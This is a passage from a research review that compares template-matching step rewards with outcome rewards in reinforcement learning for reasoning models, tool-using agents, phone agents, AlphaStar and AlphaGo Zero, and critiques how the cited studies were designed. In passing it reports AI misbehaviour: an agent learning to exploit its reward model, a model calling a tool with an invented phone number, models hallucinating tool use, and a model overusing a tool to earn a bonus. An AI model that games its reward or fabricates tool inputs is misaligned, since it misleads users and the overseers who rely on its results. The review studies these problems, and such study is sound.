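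Lee and colleagues trained the same 7B model as Deng and colleagues, for 240 steps, with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. GRPO and RLOO compare an attempt with others at the same problem. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a separate network to estimate the baseline. GSPO resembles GRPO but limits each update according to the probability of the whole solution instead of each token.

They reported that TACReward raised the average score under GSPO from 17.2 to 32.5, or 89%, and lowered it by 6.5% under PPO. These averages leave out two of the seven benchmarks, MATH500 and AIME 2024, because the model may have seen their problems before. However, the 32.5 includes all seven, as does the 24.3 that Lee and colleagues give for the starting model. The averages on the same five benchmarks are:

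| Algorithm | Without TACReward | With TACReward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 |
| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 30.7 |

The starting model's average on those five is 19.4, not the published 24.3, which makes it look as if all four outcome-only runs made the model worse. Only the GSPO run did. GSPO's improvement with TACReward is still large, at 79%, but the outcome-only GSPO run is a weak baseline. It scored exactly the same as the starting model on four of the seven benchmarks and had apparently learned very little. GSPO with TACReward gains 8.4 points over the best outcome-only run, PPO's, compared with 13.5 over outcome-only GSPO.

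Much of the pattern comes from one Korean college entrance exam with 30 questions. With TACReward, GSPO's score on it rose from 5 correct answers to 16, while PPO's fell from 11 to 7. On the other four benchmarks, both improved, GSPO from 17.3 to 25.1 and PPO from 18.7 to 20.2. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between the algorithms to GSPO's treatment of each solution as a single unit, which suits a reward that gives one score per solution. They may be right, but a drop of four exam questions is weak evidence that TACReward harms PPO.

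Lee and colleagues describe 240 steps as early training. They also trained two models for 3,000 steps with GSPO and TACReward. On the same five benchmarks, a 7B model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 improved from 40.8 to 52.2. A 1.5B model improved only from 32.2 to 33.7, and its AIME scores fell. Lee and colleagues compare these models with other groups' published models, which had different training data, and give no benchmark scores for an outcome-only GSPO run of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the 7B model's 11-point gain came from the structural reward.

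TACReward seems to tolerate a weak teacher. Lee and colleagues replaced R1, which solved 94% of the training problems, with smaller teachers, the weakest of which solved 68%. The trained model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 16.5 to 13.6. They call the loss marginal, although it is about a sixth of the score. Their explanation is that a wrong solution can still have a sensible structure. However, the named starting model scored 32.2 elsewhere in the same paper, about twice as high as any model in the teacher comparison. The test suggests that a better teacher helps only a little more than a worse one, but it can't reliably show whether either is better than no teacher.

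Rewarding structure may help even without a teacher's solution to match. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of a model's reasoning without checking its answers. With GRPO, this raised mathematics scores by a relative 11.9%, compared with 11.1% for training on correct answers. With PPO, the relative gains were 9.1% and 8.8%, respectively. Some of TACReward's benefit could therefore come from better-organised reasoning in general rather than from following the teacher's order.

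### Matching intermediate calculations

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, also used GSM8K, but with a much smaller model of 0.5 billion parameters. Their step reward is the share of the model's steps whose calculation matches one in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. A valid calculation earns nothing if it is not in the reference. They also tried mixtures of this reward and an outcome reward.

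| Weight on matching steps | Weight on the final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

A lead of ten points on 1,319 test questions is far too large to come from the choice of questions. It could still come partly from luck in training, since Palandye and colleagues ran each version only once. They suggest that the two rewards interfered with each other at a weight of 10%, but the dip there might also mean that results vary by several points from run to run. The matching reward also contains much of the outcome reward, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer.

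The paper's abstract says the step reward also improves reasoning, but its measurements on 45 questions suggest the opposite. Of the step-trained model's solutions, 22% were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome training and 60% for the mixture with 90% of the weight on steps. The step-trained model's solutions also differed most from the reference length. Surprisingly, 64% of its steps earned the matching reward, compared with 77% for the outcome-trained model, which was not rewarded for matching. On this evidence, step matching taught the small model to get more answers right, but with longer and messier solutions.

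This result also suggests that matching can help on problems that are not nearly impossible. Before training, the model could already answer a third of the questions without writing out any reasoning. Training with an outcome reward therefore had plenty of correct answers to reinforce, but matching still performed better.

### Step scores without a template

Several newer experiments reward steps that a model, rather than a human labeller, judges to be good. In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a judge scored the steps of a 3-billion-parameter model's attempts at AIME problems. When it scored each step in isolation, the trained model barely improved, because a step can be correct and still build on an earlier mistake. Training worked much better when every step after the first mistake received zero. SRL avoids this problem by giving the model the teacher's earlier steps, so each new step builds on correct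 work.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that raw scores from a process reward model can favour fluent solutions with wrong answers. The method adjusts the scores of wrong solutions so that they still rank these solutions against one another but no longer raise them as a group. Training with the adjusted scores improved first-attempt accuracy on several benchmarks. TACReward lacks this protection because it adds the same structural score whether the answer is right or wrong.

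Even a sound step score may add little to a good answer check. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* includes a direct comparison on hard problems. The table shows averages over MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25, where the model scored 31.0 before training:

| Reward | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Correct final answer and a judge's credit for steps | 31.8 | 33.9 |

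Step credit slowed the model down at first but left it 0.8 points ahead at the end. That lead is too small to mean much, because repeating the evaluation of a single model could move its MATH500 score by about a point.

A reward can also be learned from demonstrations without a fixed template. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good solutions were the expert's and any from the model that agreed with the expert's answer. The bad ones were the model's other solutions and deliberately corrupted copies of the expert's. They then rewarded the model with the critic's score for the end of the solution, for every fifteenth token, or for every token.

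Scoring only the end of each solution worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a 7B model reached 85.8% this way and only 38.4% when the critic scored every token, while ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations gave 70.1%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the gap to the critic's mistakes, which do more harm when every token's score counts. Although the token-by-token critic usually worked less well as a reward, it was good at finding errors. When the researchers planted a mistake in a correct solution, its score dropped most sharply within seven tokens of the mistake in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

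### Problems the model never solves

The clearest case for using a teacher's steps comes from problems on which outcome reward has nothing to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gathered 738 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 512 attempts at each. The model's success rate on such a problem is therefore probably below 0.6%, so fewer than one in twenty groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Training on these problems with GRPO did not change the model's test scores. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered most scores, as in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The best results came from a version of DAgger, which trained the model on its own attempts and used the reference solutions as feedback.

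A teacher's solution therefore helps on such problems, but rewarding the model for resembling it is only one way to use it. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives the model privileged guidance during training so that it sometimes succeeds and reinforcement learning can begin. R³ similarly starts the model partway through a teacher's solution. A model trained this way can learn to finish a solution without learning to begin one, a weakness that *PIVOT* (2026) examines. In its experiments, giving the model the opening of a teacher's solution and rewarding the final answer brought limited gains, even with better openings. Training the model to write those openings as well brought larger gains. SRL also trains the early steps directly, which may be why it scored higher than R³ on AIME24 (13.2% to 10.0% over 32 attempts). R³ scored slightly higher on the easier AMC23.

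Whether a problem is this hard depends on the model. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure, so it rarely learns anything from an outcome reward. At a success rate of 10%, the share is 57%, and at 50% it is over 99%. Step matching should therefore help most at the start of training on problems the model rarely solves, and its advantage should shrink as the model begins to succeed. Deng and colleagues' best result fits this account: it came from matching steps first and rewarding answers afterwards.

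Deng and colleagues say that even in mathematical reasoning, step matching needs good teacher solutions that divide cleanly into steps and a model capable enough to write coherently.

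## Training experiments with agents that use tools

Unlike a model solving a mathematics problem, which only produces text, an agent that runs commands, calls tools or taps a phone's screen changes its environment as it goes, so an early mistake can alter every later step. Complete attempts are also slow and expensive to run. Many researchers have therefore rewarded individual steps. Some compare each step with a recorded sequence of actions, some ask a model to judge it, and some infer its value from how attempts ended.

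### A teacher's commands in software repair

After their experiments in mathematics, Deng and colleagues applied SRL to bugs in real software. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code, and used 5,000 trajectories in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced a correct fix. They cut these into steps to make 134,000 training examples. The reward for each example is the similarity between the model's command and Claude's. This is template matching, because the reward doesn't depend on what the command would do.

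They tested the model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from open-source projects:

| Model | Fixed when given the right files | Fixed end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| SWE-Gym-7B (imitation) | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| SRL | 14.8% | 8.6% |

In the end-to-end test, these percentages correspond to 16, 21 and 43 bugs. SRL's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of bugs, but its cause is unclear. Another group made SWE-Gym-7B by fine-tuning the same starting model on different trajectories. We can't separate the benefit of the similarity reward from the benefit of Claude's data without a model trained to imitate the same 5,000 trajectories.

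The experiment also did not train a model on outcome rewards for comparison. Deng and colleagues explain that long transcripts, slow responses from the environment and slow checking of fixes make such training difficult. Their mathematics experiments did include this comparison. Rewarding similarity to the teacher's whole solution worked slightly better than rewarding correct answers, and rewarding similarity at each step worked slightly better still, so the template and the denser feedback each seem to have helped a little. Nobody has separated these two effects for software.

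The test was also narrower than the training. In the end-to-end version, a fixed program prompted the model to pick the files to change and then to write the fix. The results are good evidence that the repairs improved, but only weak evidence that the agent could carry out a long investigation on its own after departing from the steps Claude took.

### Strict and partial credit for tool calls

Qian and colleagues had a better control for the data. They trained four models with ToolRL's partial-credit reward on 4,000 examples, and fine-tuned the same models to imitate the same examples. These are the overall scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use:

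| Model | Before training | Imitation | Partial-credit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

For the Qwen models, rewarding matches clearly worked better than imitating the same calls. But most of the improvement was on short tasks. In the multi-turn part of the benchmark, where a model must continue from its own earlier calls, the 7B model reached 18.1% and the other three stayed below 4%. Like SRL, ToolRL trains on one step at a time and supplies the correct earlier steps.

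The training carried over to a task without a template. Bamboogle is a set of questions that the models answered with a web search tool, and only the final answer counted. The 3B Qwen model improved from 52.0% to 60.0%. The 7B model improved from 69.6% to 72.0%, or three more correct answers out of 125. Training the 7B model by imitation instead cut its score to 30.4%. Qian and colleagues didn't train a model on final answers for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether training on matching calls prepared the models better.

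Another experiment added a reward for longer reasoning to the usual reward. This lowered the 1.5B model's BFCL score from 46.2 to 33.2, and its accuracy at recognising when no tool was relevant fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. Extra feedback can therefore do harm when it rewards something unrelated to the task.

Qian and colleagues report that splitting the match into finer parts makes learning more stable and effective. But their formula can reward the wrong action. Suppose the reference call looks up order 123 and the agent cancels that order instead. The agent gets no points for the tool's name but full points for the argument's name and value, so it scores 2 out of 3, which becomes a reward of 1 when rescaled to run from −3 to 3. An all-or-nothing rule would give it the lowest possible score. *MATCH* (2026) describes a compromise called Tool-Zero, which changes how strict the partial credit is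 as training proceeds.

In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) compared strict and partial credit by training Qwen3-8B with each rule on the same data, first on existing data and then on a new dataset of their own. They measured multi-turn accuracy on BFCL and how often the model hallucinated tool use when no tool, or only an irrelevant one, was available.

| Reward and data | Multi-turn accuracy | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool |
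|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, existing data | 47.2 | 63.3 | 37.2 |
| Partial, existing data | 48.9 | 58.7 | 31.1 |
| Strict, new data | 51.9 | 55.6 | 26.6 |
| Partial, new data | 53.0 | 55.5 | 29.8 |

The runs in the first two rows used different datasets, so only the last two rows compare the rules fairly. There, partial credit gave 1.1 points higher accuracy but 3.2 points more hallucination with an irrelevant tool. The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of rule, since switching to the new data raised accuracy by more than 4 points under both rules.

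### Getting information before acting

Lu and colleagues built the new data around one failure. When a request lacked a value that a tool needed, Qwen3-8B identified the missing value in its reasoning 95% of the time but asked the user for it only 65% of the time. In one case, it reasoned that it should ask for a phone number, then called the tool with a made-up one. Some existing training datasets contain few examples of asking for missing values. In ToolRL's 4,000 examples, the correct response is to call the tool about 87% of the time.

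The new collection has about 30,000 examples of five situations. The agent may have everything it needs, need to ask the user, need to look something up, have no suitable tool, or have already finished. If the right call comes at step k, the reward is

0.8^(k − 1)

which falls by half if the agent made unnecessary calls. If the agent attempts the action before it has the required information, the attempt ends with a reward of zero. A refund agent that needed one lookup first would earn 0.8 for looking up the order and then issuing the refund, and nothing for issuing it straight away. Where the recording continues past that call, the agent must also take the right next step.

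Lu and colleagues call this an outcome reward, but much of it rewards expected steps. The program checks the tool's name and arguments against a recorded call, and it enforces an order of steps by giving a zero when the agent acts too early.

The full method adds a score for every token. A frozen copy of the original model is given a reference route for each of two situations: the actual one and a paired one, such as the same request with the phone number supplied. It estimates how likely the token is in each, and tokens that are more likely in the actual situation get a positive score. The step feedback therefore comes from a model's estimates, guided by a template.

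| Model | Training | Multi-turn accuracy | Hallucination, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 39.8 | 49.9 |
| | Task reward only | 46.9 | 54.7 |
| | With token scores | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| | Task reward only | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| | With token scores | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| | Task reward only | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| | With token scores | 54.8 | 45.0 |

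Most of the gain in accuracy came from the task reward, and the token scores added between 0.5 and 2.2 points. The task reward alone increased hallucination in all three models, and adding the token scores brought it below its original level. However, strict one-step matching on the same data reduced the 8B model's hallucination rate to 55.6, slightly lower than the full method's 56.1. The token scores may therefore partly correct a problem that the longer training attempts introduced. The rule against acting too early applied both with and without the token scores, so measuring its effect would require another run without the rule.

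Rewarding a useful step can also encourage it where it does no good. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studies models that can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers, and another added a bonus of 0.1 when the model used the tool and answered correctly. With the same amount of training, the bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool much more often, where it helped and where it did harm.

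### Recorded taps and success on a live phone

Agents that operate phones and websites offer the clearest comparison between matching expected steps and finishing the task. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of people and programs using apps. At each recorded step, the model sees the screen and chooses an action. It gets full credit only if the action is the same type as the recorded one, any text overlaps enough with the recorded text, and any tap lands inside the recorded target.

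They then compared this step accuracy with success on AndroidWorld, where the agent must complete each task in live apps. OpenAI's models worked with a second model that located targets on the screen.

| Agent | Steps matching the recording | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 48.7% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |

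GPT-4o and GUI-Libra-3B match the recordings equally often, but GPT-4o completes far more live tasks. GUI-Libra-8B has the highest match score in the table but completes fewer live tasks than GPT-5.

Part of the explanation is that many screens allow several good actions, but the recording shows only one. Suppose an agent takes the recorded action 60% of the time, a different but valid action 38% of the time, and a wrong one 2% of the time. Its match score is 60%. Over ten independent steps, it would follow the recording exactly in only 0.6% of attempts but make no mistakes in 82%.

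Yang and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on live success, under the assumption that every failure includes at least one invalid action:

success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − V)

H is the number of steps, M is the match score, and V is the probability that the agent takes a valid action that isn't in the recording. C measures how much more often the agent visits some situation than that situation appears in the recordings. If C is 1, the agent in the example must succeed at least 80% of the time. For another agent with the same match score but a V of only 20%, the lower limit on the success rate would be below zero, which guarantees nothing, so the match score alone can't distinguish the two agents.

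*UItron* (2025) points out that an agent on a live device can explore and correct its mistakes, whereas in tests on recordings, one mismatched step fails the whole task.

Errors in the recordings lower the match score too. Yang and colleagues found that about 20% of the steps in AndroidControl, a widely used collection, had the wrong action or position, and corrected them for their tests. Loose matching raises the score. *Bel* (2026) examines a script that accepts any action close enough to the recorded point, even if the agent declared the task finished there instead of tapping.

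A few benchmarks allow more than one route. In *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators listed several valid actions for each step, and the resulting step scores correlated with success in live tests. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several people's recordings into a graph and accepts any path through it that reaches the end, but an agent still fails if it finds a route nobody recorded.

Despite these weaknesses, rewarding the model for matching a single recording improved its performance on live tasks. The 3B model completed 3.5% of live tasks before training, 13.0% after the researchers' improved form of imitation, and 25.2% after further training with the matching reward, which used recordings from the same collection. Reinforcement learning on recorded steps therefore taught the model something that imitation had not. Yang and colleagues did not test a reward for live success, because training on live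 devices is slow and expensive, so we don't know how an outcome reward would have compared.

A KL penalty also helped, although many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. Without the penalty, the training reward rose just as fast, but the 3B model completed only 21.7% of live tasks. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered live success to 20.0%. Yang and colleagues also found that, across versions of their models saved at different points in training, the correlation between step accuracy and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it.

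They also reduced the penalty for actions that didn't match the recording. If few attempts in a group match, the mismatches may well include valid alternatives, so the algorithm shrinks their negative advantages. As more attempts match, it treats a mismatch more like a real mistake. This raised the 4B model's live success rate from 39.1% to 42.6%, a gain of only about four tasks, but the model also improved from 22.2% to 24.4% on a set of web tasks.

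### Step rewards inferred from outcomes

Developers can also get denser feedback without a recorded route. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model alongside the agent to prefer successful attempts over failed ones. An action's step reward is then

β × ln(second model's probability of the action ÷ agent's previous probability of it)

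Actions get a positive reward if the second model has learned to associate them with success. The algorithm computes one advantage from the step rewards and another from the final result, then adds them.

They tested the method on WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. All the agents started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and the trained ones' success rates are averages over three runs:

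| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Final result only (RLOO) | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| Final result and comparisons between identical situations (GiGPO) | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Final result and inferred step rewards | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The last row uses the same algorithm as the RLOO row, so its lead of 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban is good evidence that denser feedback helps on its own, without a template. The source of the feedback also mattered. In single runs on VisualSokoban, adding the puzzle's built-in step rewards raised success from 85.9% to 87.5%, while adding the inferred ones raised it to 93.0%.

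Gains were much smaller on the third test, a set of role-played conversations called SOTOPIA. On hard scenarios, scores rose by up to 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, which Liu and colleagues report as improvements of 14% and 48%. The larger gain, from 6.68 to 7.16, is about 7%.

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasonRAG, a web search agent, and compares it with Search-R1, which learns from final answers. ReasonRAG gets separate rewards for writing a search query, extracting evidence and answering. The researchers estimated the reward for each step by completing the search from that point several times and checking the answers, and they reduced the reward for longer routes. ReasonRAG did better across five benchmarks with 5,000 training examples, compared with 90,000 for Search-R1.

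The count behind this apparent eighteenfold reduction leaves out the extra searches needed to score the steps. The two agents differed in their data and training procedure as well as their rewards. A fair test of step feedback would train an agent with rewards only for final answers, using the same 5,000 questions and the same total number of searches.

Information from intermediate steps can also save computation, even when it doesn't improve the agent. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a model to predict whether an unfinished attempt would succeed, by comparing its actions and tool results with those of earlier attempts at the same task. During training on the retail tasks in *τ²-Bench*, they stopped attempts once the prediction was confident and used the predicted result as the reward. This cut computation by up to 47.3%, and the agent's success rate stayed within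 one standard deviation of the rate under ordinary training.

### Demonstrations and exploration in a text game

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) compares two sources of step rewards, outcomes and demonstrations, in ALFWorld. In this text game, an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Choudhury used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model throughout and first fine-tuned it on examples of play.

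AgentPRM estimates the value of each action from outcomes. It collects many attempts, groups those in which the agent took the same action in the same situation, and averages the rewards that followed. A process reward model learns to predict these averages, the agent trains with the predictions as its reward, and the cycle repeats. InversePRM uses no outcome reward. Its reward model learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's own, using 10,000 demonstrations by a larger model that solved 91.0% of the test games. This is closer to rewarding expected steps than AgentPRM is, but unlike a fixed template of steps, InversePRM can score an action in a situation that no demonstration reached.

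| Training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM | 73.9% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| InversePRM | 82.8% | 86.6% | – |

InversePRM and AgentPRM both started at a success rate of 64.9%. Only imitating the expert's demonstrations gave 63.4%, so the demonstrations were useful only when the agent could also practise in the game. InversePRM learned faster, but after two rounds it led AgentPRM by only one game out of 134.

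Two further experiments suggest why InversePRM was faster. Choudhury repeated AgentPRM's first round with the same reward model and changed only how the agent explored. When half of the practice situations came from the expert's games, success peaked at 82%. When the agent was instead prompted to think of possible strategies and try them, success peaked at 84% without the expert's games. Because these are peaks of training curves, small differences from InversePRM's 82.8% mean little. Still, much of the demonstrations' early benefit may have come from leading the agent to useful situations, which better exploration can also do.

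An older policy can help train an agent without the agent having to imitate it. With only 10,000 attempts to learn from, AgentPRM's reward model was noisy, and the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then gave each action's advantage under an older policy half the weight in that action's target value. Training became stable and the success rate reached 82%, compared with 65% for the older policy. Some of that stability probably came from extra data, since Choudhury estimated the older policy's values from 70,000 attempts.

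Choudhury did not train an agent directly on final success, so these results can't show how much the step rewards added to an ordinary outcome reward. The reward model also needed regular retraining, because the agent eventually learned to exploit it.

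## Experiments with new conditions and new solutions

In Choudhury's text game, an expert's demonstrations seem to have helped partly by leading the agent to useful situations early in training. Google DeepMind used human games for a similar purpose, on a far larger scale, to train its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar. AlphaStar is also the classic case of an adherence reward.

### AlphaStar and human build orders

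StarCraft players gather resources, make buildings and fighting units, and lose when they have no buildings left. The AI agent AlphaStar chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before a game ends. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains why trial and error alone works badly under these conditions. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first use air units clumsily and lose more often, so training discourages it from using air units before it has learned what they can do.

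The researchers therefore began with imitation, training a network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. From each game, they also extracted a template that listed the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them (the build order), and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game. The network received the template as an extra input, so it learned to play in the style the template described. The researchers left this input blank in a tenth of cases.

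Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues drew templates at random from the human games and rewarded the main agents for following them. One reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, and another on the number of differences between their lists. Each of these two rewards was active 25% of the time. In some games, the agent had no template and chose its own strategy. Throughout training, a KL penalty kept the agent's action probabilities close to those of the imitation policy.

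This template is much looser than the one for refunds. It sets the order of only 20 items in a game of several thousand actions, and the agent learns how to fight from wins and losses. The template also changes from game to game, so the agent keeps practising many openings instead of settling on one.

To measure what the human data contributed, the researchers added its uses one at a time:

| Training | Elo rating |
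|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty and human templates | 1,540 |

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent is rated 418, so the agent without human data was weaker than even that opponent. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation gained only 84 points. The KL penalty added another 380, and the templates added 140. By the paper's formula, an agent with a 380-point lead wins about 83% of games, and one with a 140-point lead wins about 64%.

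The adherence reward therefore helped, but less than starting from human play and staying near it. The reward may not account for all of the 140 points, because the templates also gave the agent information about which strategy to play. The experiment used one map, one pairing of StarCraft's three races, and shorter training than the full system. Some test opponents had trained on particular human strategies, which may have favoured an agent that had practised such strategies too.

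The version that played the public had no template to follow. It reached ratings between 5,835 and 6,275 on the official server, depending on the race it played, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The imitation-only agents averaged 3,699, above 84% of players. DeepMind's announcement of these results, *AlphaStar* (2019), quotes the professional player Diego Schwimer, who describes the program's strategies and style as "entirely its own". This suggests that practising human openings didn't confine the agent to them, though it is one expert's impression and not a count of new strategies.

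AlphaStar's public games tested it against new opponents more than under new conditions. StarCraft's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the games, and DeepMind used only the four maps that remained from the old set. During training, the main agents also improved against 17 held-out opponents with hand-picked strategies.

### AlphaGo Zero and game results

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero without any human games. They started it from random play and rewarded it only for winning. Before each move, the program looked ahead by running 1,600 simulations guided by its neural network. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities towards those the search produced, and its prediction of the winner towards the actual result. The network therefore had a target for every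 move, as in imitation, but the target came from the program's own search and improved as the network did.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The two programs differed in network design as well as in their use of human games, so human data can't explain the whole gap. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This comparison is fairer because Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but began with human games. Master also used hand-designed input features, so the starting point wasn't the only difference.

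Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting the experts, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations that were previously unknown. A reward for following the standard sequences would have discouraged those variations, as it does any new route. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that the method is powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

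Human data mattered a lot in StarCraft but little in Go because exploration is much easier in Go. A player can pass or choose from at most 361 points, and AlphaGo Zero's training games ended after no more than 722 moves. The program can score any final board, so even a game between two random players produces a winner, and the results are useful for training from the first game.

AlphaGo Zero also had a perfect simulator. It had the exact rules and the full board position, so it could compute the position that any sequence of moves would produce. StarCraft hides much of the opponent's activity. AlphaStar didn't search ahead with a model of the game and had to learn from the games it played.

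Go and StarCraft both have a clear winner, but a win is a better guide to strength in Go. Many StarCraft strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million such circles among their agents, nearly all involving specialists trained to exploit other agents' weaknesses. An agent can therefore learn to beat its current opponents while forgetting how to beat earlier ones.

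A refund agent has few tools, so it can find a working route more easily than AlphaStar could. However, it has no perfect simulator of customers, and its final database doesn't record whether it followed the privacy rule. In Go, a program that wins has also followed the rules, because it considers only legal moves. AlphaGo Zero shows how far a complete and reliable outcome reward can take an agent, but many office tasks lack such a reward.

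### Imitation and reinforcement learning under changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on changed rules. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, here means training a model to imitate expert answers. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north", then had to answer with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks.

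All the models in the main comparison started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already imitated some expert answers. The researchers then spent equal amounts of computation on further imitation or on reinforcement learning. The table shows results under the new rules, as games solved for cards and as correct individual steps for navigation:

| Task | Starting model | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
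|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More imitation training made the model worse in every row of the table, while reinforcement learning made it better. In the card game, adding examples with mistakes and feedback to the imitation data didn't prevent the decline.

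Chu and colleagues present this as evidence for outcome rewards, but only the card game clearly fits that description. In the card game, the model earned 5 points for an equation that made 24 and lost points for various failures. In navigation, it earned 1 point for each correct action and lost 1 for each wrong one. The researchers' accuracy measure counts an action as correct if it matches the expert's at that position. The navigation reward is thus very close to an adherence reward, and it produced the larger gains.

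The navigation results suggest that a model rewarded for matching an expert's steps can handle a new rule far better than one that only copies them. They don't show whether an outcome reward would have done even better. The written directions also largely fix the route, so the model has little chance to find a valid alternative.

Despite the gains on single steps, neither method completed more than 1% of the routes from images under the new rule. Reinforcement learning did much better when the rule stayed the same but the place changed. After training in New York, the model completed 14 of 18 routes in nine cities (77.8%). The starting model completed 3, and the model with more imitation training completed 2.

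The amount of imitation training before reinforcement learning also affected the results. Without any, reinforcement learning on the card game failed in every run, because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the program couldn't score. After too much, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's ability to follow the new navigation rule. Reinforcement learning also worked better when the model had more chances to correct its mistakes. With the same amount of computation, it improved card-game results under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten tries with feedback, and by 0.48 points when it had one.

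The data used for imitation may explain part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering that data to improve performance under new conditions. It also notes that small models sometimes reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

### Problems solved in many attempts

A model can follow a new rule without finding any new solutions. To look for those, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

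1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise a model's average success rate and still reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average success rate is 16%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 40%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

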